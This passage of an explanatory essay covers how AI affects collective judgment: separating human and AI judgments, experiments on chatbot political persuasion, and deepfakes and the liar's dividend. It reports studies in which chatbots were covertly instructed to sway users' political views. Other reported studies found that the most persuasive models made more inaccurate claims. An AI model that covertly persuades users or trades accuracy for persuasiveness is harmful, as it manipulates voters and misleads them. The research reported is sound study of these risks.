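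People made better decisions with three advisers than with one, but five were no better than three. If the advisers had made independent errors and people had simply followed the majority, accuracy would have risen from 70% with one adviser to 78% with three and 84% with five. The advisers were small statistical models that the researchers had trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared errors, which could explain why five did not help more. People may also have found five opinions too much to take in.

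When the advisers nearly all agreed, people relied on them too much, but a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused people and made the advice harder to use well. GPT-4o wrote the advisers' explanations, but the advisers weren't chatbots, so people might respond differently to ChatGPT and Gemini.

Dissent would be most useful when several assistants share an error, but shared errors make dissent rarer. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If the advisers' errors are independent, at least two advisers take each side on 95% of questions. With a latent correlation of 0.5, this happens on only 63% of questions. People may then read too much into the agreement they see. In *Position*, a paper on AI and public deliberation, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) describe research on "correlation neglect", the tendency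 to treat related sources as independent and so become overconfident.

### Keeping human and AI judgments separate

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure in which a person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person has to judge only the disputed cases.

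This procedure did better than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average, because the second person, who broke the tie, was much more likely to agree with the AI when it was right. Tiebreakers chose the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. People who had already disagreed with the AI switched to its correct answer about half as often. However, tiebreakers were also more likely than people who received advice to accept the AI's errors.

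*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that if two judges are each right more often than chance, their agreement suggests that they are correct. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time. If the person copies the AI, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so their agreement is no further evidence that the answer is correct.

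The advantage of separate judgments depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with advice, separate judgments were right about 10 percentage points more often when the AI was right and 12 points less often when it was wrong. If those differences held for other systems, separate judgments would be better whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. The people must also have some ability of their own. In a comparison with AI systems that explained their advice, separate judgments did worse in three of 16 conditions, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

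A planning committee could use this procedure for decisions with a clear right answer, although it would need a second person to break the tie in roughly a quarter to a half of cases. A referendum has no tiebreaker, so the results mainly support voters making up their minds separately. They don't show that separate judgment best protects a large electorate when the AI is wrong, because the procedure did worse than advice in those cases.

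Other research also finds that people and AI systems do better when someone combines their separate judgments. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* reports that 12 models together forecast 31 events about as accurately as 925 people. When the researchers showed two of the models the people's median forecast, the models became 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked even better. Like people, the models seem to have underused the advice.

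People can contribute variety even when each of them is less accurate than the AI. In emotion-recognition tests, *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) found that larger groups of people were much more accurate than smaller ones, while adding more answers from GPT-4o to a group of its answers improved accuracy little or slightly reduced it. The human groups reached 99.8% accuracy on one task, compared with 95.9% for the GPT-4o groups.

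Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested mixed groups on a task closer to politics. People and 18 models judged whether headlines about men and women, young and old people, or Black and white Americans were real. Half of the headlines had the two groups swapped, so that a headline about men doing better financially than women became one about women doing better than men. Someone who believes good news more readily about one group than another will make predictable mistakes.

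Averaging several models' answers sometimes made the bias worse, because the models tended to share it. Groups that mixed people and models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, and had negligible bias. But the best results required learning how much weight to give each member on each type of headline, using headlines whose status the researchers already knew. A town voting once on a flood barrier has no similar set of known answers from which to learn those weights.

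Without a record, the simplest choice is to count the AI as one member. If the council in the first example averaged its separate guesses with the AI's answer of 112, the result would be 106.75, with a squared error of about 46. That error is larger than if the council ignored the AI (25) but smaller than if everyone moved halfway toward its answer (72). With the more accurate answer of 101, the squared error would be 16, so the council would improve less than if everyone had moved halfway. In a town of 10,000 voters, an AI with a single vote would have almost no effect.

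### Sharing reasons without losing independence

Combining separate judgments makes good use of what each person already concluded, but it can't spread a fact that only a few of them know, as discussion can. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which one minute of discussion in small groups made the combined estimates more accurate than those of people who had judged alone.

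Exchanging reasons may improve a group's accuracy more than exchanging numbers. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of AI models estimated quantities from pictures. Their estimates improved when they saw each other's answers, and improved more when they discussed them. The answers they agreed on were also more accurate than the average of their first estimates. The study reports that these results mirror those found with people.

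Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, argues that language models could improve discussion in democratic assemblies by replacing human expert advisers. Experts are scarce, especially in poorer countries, and often struggle to explain their work to outsiders. Interest groups and colleagues may also pressure them. A model is always available, can answer follow-up questions in plain language, and can connect findings from different fields. A town council member could ask it how a new barrier would affect both insurance costs and fish. Answering that question might otherwise take two experts and several weeks.

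Špecián accepts that models can invent facts, but he worries more about values, because an adviser has to decide what to emphasize and a model might favor some goals over others without this being obvious. He argues that discussion and majority voting already protect assemblies from bad human advice and would also protect them from bad AI advice. He also suggests further safeguards, such as training models specifically for the role, teaching representatives to ask better questions, and having AI advisers argue against each other.

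The argument about voting is weaker than the rest because a majority can repeat the mistake of an adviser most members rely on, whether that adviser is an AI system or a trusted human expert. Opposing AI advisers would help as opposing parties do, as long as one of them has the right answer. Špecián also leaves out combinations of human and AI advisers to keep his comparison simple, though the experiments on mixed groups suggest these may be the best option.

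His proposal covers assemblies, not general elections. Enríquez and colleagues want to use AI to bring discussion to far more people than citizens' assemblies, which usually have 50 to 200 members because they need venues, trained facilitators and payment for participants. AI systems could prompt people to reflect before they comment, moderate arguments, translate, and summarize thousands of contributions. They could also mediate by using everyone's comments to draft a statement the group might accept. Enríquez and colleagues insist that such systems should support people's judgment and never replace it.

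A summary can still mislead everyone who reads it, even if it makes no recommendation. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views, and the summaries could also omit facts that few people know. Suppose 1,000 residents each write one comment about the barrier, and 30 of them remember that the river once broke through an old drainage tunnel. Residents who know about the tunnel have a 60% chance of voting correctly, and the others have a 45% chance.

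| How residents learn from the comments | Average competence | Majority in a large town |
|---|---|---|
| They read none of them | about 45% | Wrong |
| Each reads 20 comments chosen at random | about 52% | Correct |
| All read an AI summary that mentions the tunnel | 60% | Correct |
| All read an AI summary that leaves it out | about 45% | Wrong |

Reading at random works because almost half of the residents come across the tunnel at least once. A good summary works better because it tells everyone about the tunnel, but a summary that lists only the most common points would probably leave it out, since only 3% of people mentioned it. Residents who never share what they know also vote the wrong way, so complete independence is no better than a summary that omits the tunnel.

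The town can reduce the conflict between sharing reasons and staying independent by doing the two at different times. Residents could write down their estimates and reasons before they see anyone else's or the assistant's, then discuss the reasons and vote in private. The AI system's summary can only include the memory of the tunnel if the residents who have it write it down before reading what everyone else thinks. Sending each resident a few randomly chosen comments along with the summary would give the town a second chance to learn what the summary missed.

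## How far AI can persuade voters

Randomly chosen comments and good summaries help a town whose residents want to find the right answer. But a company that hopes to build the flood barrier only wants residents to approve it, and could pay for a chatbot that argues for the barrier in every conversation, whatever the flood records show. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as "the process of altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter". That definition covers both the company's chatbot and a hydrologist who explains the river to her neighbors.

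### When persuasion misleads a majority

A hydrologist who argues for a flood barrier makes her neighbors more likely to vote correctly if she would have argued against it had the records shown a calmer river. A chatbot whose conclusion is fixed is a common cause that pushes many votes the same way, whether or not the barrier is worth building.

Suppose the town votes on many projects, half of them worth building, and each resident has a 55% chance of voting correctly. The company's chatbot then moves 8 percentage points of the vote toward building every time. Residents are now right 63% of the time about good projects and 47% of the time about bad ones. Their average is still 55%, but if the town is large, its majority vote goes from being right almost always to being right only half the time, because it approves every project. If the chatbot moved 3 points instead, residents would be right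 52% of the time about bad projects, and the majority in a large town would still reject them.

An equally persuasive rival that argued against every project to the same residents would cancel the effect, as opposing parties can, and return competence to 0.55. Opposition would raise competence above 0.55 only if people responded more strongly to the side that is right. If the correct side moved opinion by 8 points and the other side by 5, competence would rise to 0.58.

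### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group.

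| What the researchers compared | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Open-weight models with and without a second model choosing their replies | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
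| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. The most successful training method used a second model that had learned from earlier conversations which replies changed people's minds. At each turn, it scored at least 12 possible replies and picked the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With such a model, the company in the example wouldn't need a leading lab's help, and a lab's safeguards wouldn't stop it.

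Tailoring messages to each voter had little effect, though many people have worried that AI would persuade voters this way. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive either, which conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments.

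The best predictor of persuasion was information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the same instructions to rely on information made GPT-4.1 about a quarter less persuasive.

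### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

Residents who hear more facts should become better informed, provided that the facts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But instructions to use information, which made the most persuasive models still more persuasive, also made them less accurate:

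| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Such a chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive chatbot would therefore hear about seven times as many false claims as in an average conversation, but also more than three times as many true ones.

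The falsehoods seem to be a byproduct of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Training open-weight models to imitate successful conversations also made them about 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

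Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). If the same is true of voters, two opposed chatbots would cancel each other's influence without giving the correct side an advantage, because the side with fewer facts to support it could invent some.

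### Elections, ballot measures and petitions

Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues published a companion set of experiments in *Nature* in December 2025. Americans (2,306 of them) said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points, on a 100-point scale, among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland.

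*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later, and that a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice is less than one point. It also reports that the chatbots backing right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stay factual.

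Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, and the effect reached double digits. Voters probably hold weaker views about an unfamiliar measure than about a presidential candidate, and the ballot shows no party label to guide them.

How many votes change when opinion shifts on a 100-point scale depends on how many people start near the midpoint. If everyone's support for the barrier fell by 4 points, only residents who had been less than 4 points above the midpoint would change sides. They would be 4% of a town whose residents were spread evenly along the scale, but a much smaller share of a town where most people felt strongly.

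People can also affect a vote by acting on views they already hold. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI models to encourage 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and prompting the model to focus on information was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

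In a referendum, mobilizing one side could matter as much as persuading the other. Suppose 5,200 residents favor the barrier, 4,800 oppose it, and half of each group votes. The barrier wins by 2,600 to 2,400. If a chatbot raises turnout among opponents to 55%, they cast 2,640 votes and the barrier loses, although nobody's opinion has changed. The effect on real turnout could be much smaller than the effect on petition signing, though, because voting is harder than signing a petition and the researchers paid people to have the conversation.

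### Chatbots compared with human persuaders

An AI persuader adds to the danger only if it sways voters more than the campaigners it competes with or replaces. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no consistent evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. But with newer models, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for an advertisement. A conversation, however, takes much more of a voter's time than an advertisement.

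In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with skilled debaters, who also talked to each participant by text. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for weeks and competed for cash prizes.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
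| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

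Most of the effect faded within five to ten months. Among people the researchers contacted again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A conversation in the week before a referendum would therefore matter much more than one several months earlier, unless people had many such conversations and the effects added up.

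### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these experiments guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it has to arise by itself. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

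- The covert group's chatbot had instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The control group used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

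The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. After eight weeks, 60% had encountered it.

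| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

Low exposure explains part of this tenfold difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by about 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people in the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual shift was 0.034, which implies that people who encountered the argument moved by only about 0.07. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the smaller shift among people who did encounter the argument accounts for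 a factor of about five.

The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A remark about basic income at the end of advice on a household budget probably doesn't persuade people the way ten minutes of argument does. The bottleneck for persuasion is therefore exposure to sustained argument, which requires a user who is willing to talk about politics.

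Such conversations are rare. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. But a small share of conversations can involve many voters. If each user had 40 conversations in the month before an election, 0.51% would mean roughly one conversation about elections or voting for every five users.

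A chatbot that raised politics more often would risk losing users. Even with this restrained version, people in the covert group rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They used it no less during the experiment, however.

The study tested only one issue, on which the researchers expected opinions to be unusually easy to shift, so covert persuasion might have even less effect on immigration or in a presidential race. Paying participants probably also increased their exposure to it. But the effect could be larger if a company also trained a model to persuade, since the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. Most importantly, the average effect is weak evidence about people who seek political advice and so give a chatbot an opportunity to persuade them, like the West Virginia voter who went through his whole ballot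 with ChatGPT. People this interested in politics tend to have firm views, but perhaps not about a flood barrier or a minor local office.

### Warnings and their cost

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them seems to make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice that disclosed this intent and showed the chatbot's exact instructions. The notice reduced persuasion on all 60 political issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. But participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still changed their views.

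Distrust of AI can also keep people from correcting their mistakes. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most academic economists. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. It persuaded people, but less so when they had first been told it was biased against their party. If the economists were right, the warning left some people with misconceptions they would otherwise have given up.

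### Influence without instructions to persuade

A chatbot may also move opinions in one direction without being told to. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points toward that model's measured position. They also compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models looked moderate overall only because strongly left-wing positions on some topics offset strongly right-wing positions on others. An audit that reported only a model's average position could therefore miss a strong slant on a single topic, such as flood protection.

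*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports that models favored Joe Biden over Trump and shifted voters' leanings toward Biden without being told to. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which they had. Both groups' opinions moved toward the model's slant, even when it went against their politics. But the six models in *DeliberationBench* did not differ significantly in their effects on opinions, so the slants of ordinary assistants may be too small or too similar to push users in noticeably different directions.

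Writing assistants avoid part of the exposure problem because the user has already chosen to write about the subject. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that tended to suggest text favoring one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar effect from autocomplete suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and few people realize that the AI is influencing them.

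These surveys came right after the writing task, so they can't show how long the effect lasts. The number of people it reaches also depends on how many write about an issue before they vote. In the town, a few dozen residents might write letters to the local paper, but other residents would read them.

### Dialogues that correct false beliefs

The same technique can make people's beliefs more accurate. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand showed in 2024 that talking to a chatbot could durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than open conversation had in their own study.

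Talking people out of a conspiracy theory could change a majority from wrong to right. Suppose the barrier is worth building, but 30% of residents vote against it because they believe that the town forged the flood records. If the rest are right 68% of the time, only about 48% of all votes will be correct. If a chatbot talks a quarter of the believers out of the theory, and they become as accurate as the other residents, about 53% of votes will be correct and the barrier will probably win.

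However, Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a chatbot strengthens or weakens these beliefs depends on who gives it instructions. Correction also has the same limit as covert persuasion, because someone who thinks the records are forged has to agree to discuss them with the chatbot.

### When a one-point shift decides a vote

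The 21-point shift in the hypothetical vote overstates what a single campaign could do, even among people who have the conversation. Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each person's view, whereas the construction company's chatbot would argue for the barrier with everyone. If half of its users already supported the barrier, it could persuade only the other half, and the shift would be about 10 points. If the 4% of voters who go first to a chatbot to check midterm news all had such a conversation, the total vote would move by about 0.4 points. If the 15% who plan to seek political information from chatbots did, it would move by about 1.6 points. Both figures assume that all these chatbots argue for the same side, which ordinary assistants don't do.

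So a shift of about one point is a reasonable case to consider. In a town of 10,001 independent voters, a one-point shift toward the wrong side would have these effects:

| Competence before the shift | Competence after | Majority correct before | Majority correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.495 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.52 | 0.51 | over 99.99% | 98% |
| 0.55 | 0.54 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

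As with any small bias, the shift decides only close votes. But a company that controlled a popular assistant could produce that shift in many votes at once. If 100 towns held referendums and support for the company's side was spread evenly between 40% and 60%, a one-point shift toward that side would change the result in about five of them.

Small persuasive effects may not make majorities wrong more often over many decisions. Suppose that without persuasion, the correct side's share of the vote is spread evenly between 45% and 60%, so the majority is right two-thirds of the time. A persuader who backs the correct side half the time then adds one point to whichever side it supports. This corrects as many wrong results as it overturns right ones, so the majority is still right two-thirds of the time. But the persuader now decides the outcome whenever the correct side would otherwise have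 received between 49% and 51% of the vote, which happens in 13% of decisions.

A larger persuasive effect would also make majorities less accurate. If the persuader could move voters by 8 points, it would decide 87% of the votes, and the majority would be right only 57% of the time.

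## Synthetic media and the liar's dividend

Unlike a chatbot, which can persuade only the people who talk to it, a fake video can reach voters who never sought it out. Residents might believe a fake, such as the fabricated video of the town engineer saying the flood barrier won't work. They might also dismiss a genuine recording because the person it incriminates calls it fake. *Deep Fakes* (2019), by the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, calls the benefit to that person the liar's dividend. Finally, residents might come to trust all recordings less, even those that nobody disputes.

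Residents who trust every video are easy to fool, but if they trust none, they can't hold an official to account for conduct caught on camera.

### How forgeries weaken genuine recordings

Suppose the town votes on whether to remove a council member accused of hiding flood data. Before any recording appears, residents think there is a 20% chance that he is guilty. Incriminating recordings surface in half of the cases where an official is guilty. If a forgery surfaces in 1% of the cases where an official is innocent, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

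P(guilty | recording) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 93%.

If forgeries surface in 10% of innocent cases, the same recording raises the probability of guilt to only about 56%. The table also shows how often a resident would be right over many such cases if she always chose the more likely verdict:

| Innocent cases in which a forgery surfaces | Probability of guilt after a recording | Resident's accuracy |
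|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 1% | 93% | 89% |
| 10% | 56% | 82% |
| 15% | 45% | 80% |

A resident who saw no recordings would be right 80% of the time by finding every official innocent. At a forgery rate of 15%, recordings no longer improve on that. Even when there is a recording, guilt is still no more likely than innocence, so she ignores it. No forgery fools her, but she is wrong about every guilty official, including those caught in genuine recordings. Other residents who reason the same way are wrong in the same cases, so adding voters doesn't help, just as it doesn't when a shared report is misleading.

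Overestimating how common forgeries are can do the same damage. If forgeries surface in only 1% of innocent cases but residents think the figure is 15%, they ignore recordings and their accuracy drops from 89% to 80%.

A denial helps a guilty official more when forgeries are common. Suppose officials deny the authenticity of 90% of fake recordings and 60% of real ones. If the forgery rate is 1%, a denial lowers the probability of guilt from 93% to 89%. If the rate is 10%, a denial lowers that probability from 56% to 45%, so guilt is no longer more likely than not.

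Other evidence can make up for some of this loss. If a colleague testifies against the council member, and such testimony is three times as likely when an official is guilty as when the official is innocent, the probability of guilt rises from 56% to 79%.

### How well people recognize AI-generated video

Residents would be better protected if they could spot forgeries themselves. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 US adults clips of everyday scenes (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Half of the clips came from AI tools, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. Participants classified 62.5% of all the clips correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. On average they predicted their own scores accurately, but they overestimated how well they did compared with other people. Those who were overconfident in their judgments of individual clips were also more willing to share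 the videos.

Accuracy depends on how someone made the video. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to classify 36 clips:

| Type of clip | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| AI animation of a still image | 79% |
| Real footage | 64% |
| Real footage that AI extended beyond its frame | 49% |
| AI video from a text description | 43% |

People took 57% of the text-to-video clips for real, almost as high a share as for real footage. So a resident learns very little when a recording of the council member looks real to her. With these figures and a forgery rate of 10%, the probability of guilt rises from 56% to 58%. Asking many residents wouldn't help much, because most of them would take the typical text-to-video clip for real.

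These two experiments used silent clips, mostly of ordinary scenes. Residents might be better at judging clips of a council member whose voice and manner they know. But *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which found that people did not detect deepfakes significantly better than chance across the types of media it covered.

People also reject real footage. Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called about half of the real clips of natural environments AI-generated, so viewers might also doubt a resident's genuine video of the river overflowing. Reviewers in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) judged 22.8% of real crisis videos to be AI-generated. These rates probably overstate everyday suspicion, because people who take part in such tests are looking for fakes and about 90% of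 the videos in the crisis study were AI-generated.

An early experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) suggested that deepfakes may confuse people more than they deceive them. People who watched a deepfake of Barack Obama were more likely to feel uncertain than to believe it, and those who felt uncertain tended to trust news on social media less.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

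In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain by calling real scandals fake. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some read a report of the remarks and others watched the video.

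Participants then read a response that the researchers had written. In one version the politician called the story false and stressed how hard it is to know what is true. In another he called it false and blamed his opponents. In most of the experiments, a control group saw no response. The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations:

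| False claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | 0.17 | No significant effect |
| Opponents are behind the story | 0.21 | None in 2021, 0.14 in 2022 |

The effects for text are large enough to matter in a vote. In the 2022 experiment that used both formats, the share of participants who said they wouldn't support the politician fell from 58% to about 49%. Both claims also worked on people from the opposing party.

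It's less clear that AI has much to do with this. The gains came mainly from text reports, which people could doubt long before deepfakes existed. A false claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but not significantly more than a simple denial did, so a guilty council member might do about as well by just denying the story. Schiff and colleagues note, however, that simple denials may work better now because people know about fakes.

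The evidence on whether these claims change beliefs is mixed. In the fifth experiment, 44% of the control group believed that the politician had really made the remarks, compared with 35% to 36% of those who read a false claim. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no significant change. The claims didn't lower trust in the media compared with the politician's silence, though no more than a third of the control group trusted the media.

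These results could overstate the dividend in real politics, because participants read the denial straight after the scandal and usually heard nothing further. When the researchers added a fact-check in one experiment, the politician's gain disappeared, although it had been small. The results could also understate the dividend, because the scandals were fairly minor and the politicians had left office. Supporters of a current leader might be more eager for a reason to disbelieve a scandal.

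Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, questioned whether video protects voters from false denials. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two US state legislators slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the legislator's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a 7-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

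The experiment shows that a deepfake claim can make people doubt genuine video, but in the researchers' analysis those doubts accounted for only about 0.2 of the 1.2-point difference. Much of the rest may come from the apology, which amounts to admitting being drunk at work. The experiment can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm done by confessing because it had no group in which the legislator stayed silent. Most participants were also students judging foreign politicians.

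Both teams collected their data before tools such as Sora 2 and Veo 3 made realistic video easy to produce. If falsely calling a real video fake didn't work in 2021 because people thought video was hard to fake, it probably works better now. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison between making such a claim and staying silent to find out how much better.

### Fakes and false denials in politics

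Trust in video also makes fake videos more harmful. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos showing an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged the politician's reputation and lowered people's intention to vote for them. Text-only fakes did not. Videos made with basic editing did as much harm as AI-generated ones.

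Recognizing a deepfake may not prevent it from damaging a politician's reputation. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was false. Fact-checks did not repair all of the damage, though Dan found that they reduced it.

Campaigns used synthetic media heavily in the 2026 US midterms. Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026) cites a Wesleyan Media Project count of $137 million spent on 220 AI-generated ads through October 11, mostly by Republicans. The spending shows that campaigns expected the ads to work, but not whether they did.

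Some of these ads were partly true. In Texas, the Republican Senate nominee, Ken Paxton, released a realistic ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, made controversial statements. According to *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), the ad drew on real remarks but changed some wording and left out context. A voter who checks only whether the footage is real learns little about what Talarico actually said.

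Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Walker that the main harm from such material isn't that it will dupe people. He worries more that bad actors will dismiss something real as another deepfake. There are several examples of real or disputed evidence meeting such doubts:

- In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated. Thousands of people had been there, and other photographs and videos showed the same crowd.
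- In March 2026, during the war in Iran, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted what the *New York Times* called a "proof of life" video as AI spread doubt about what was real. The encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend* cites the report.
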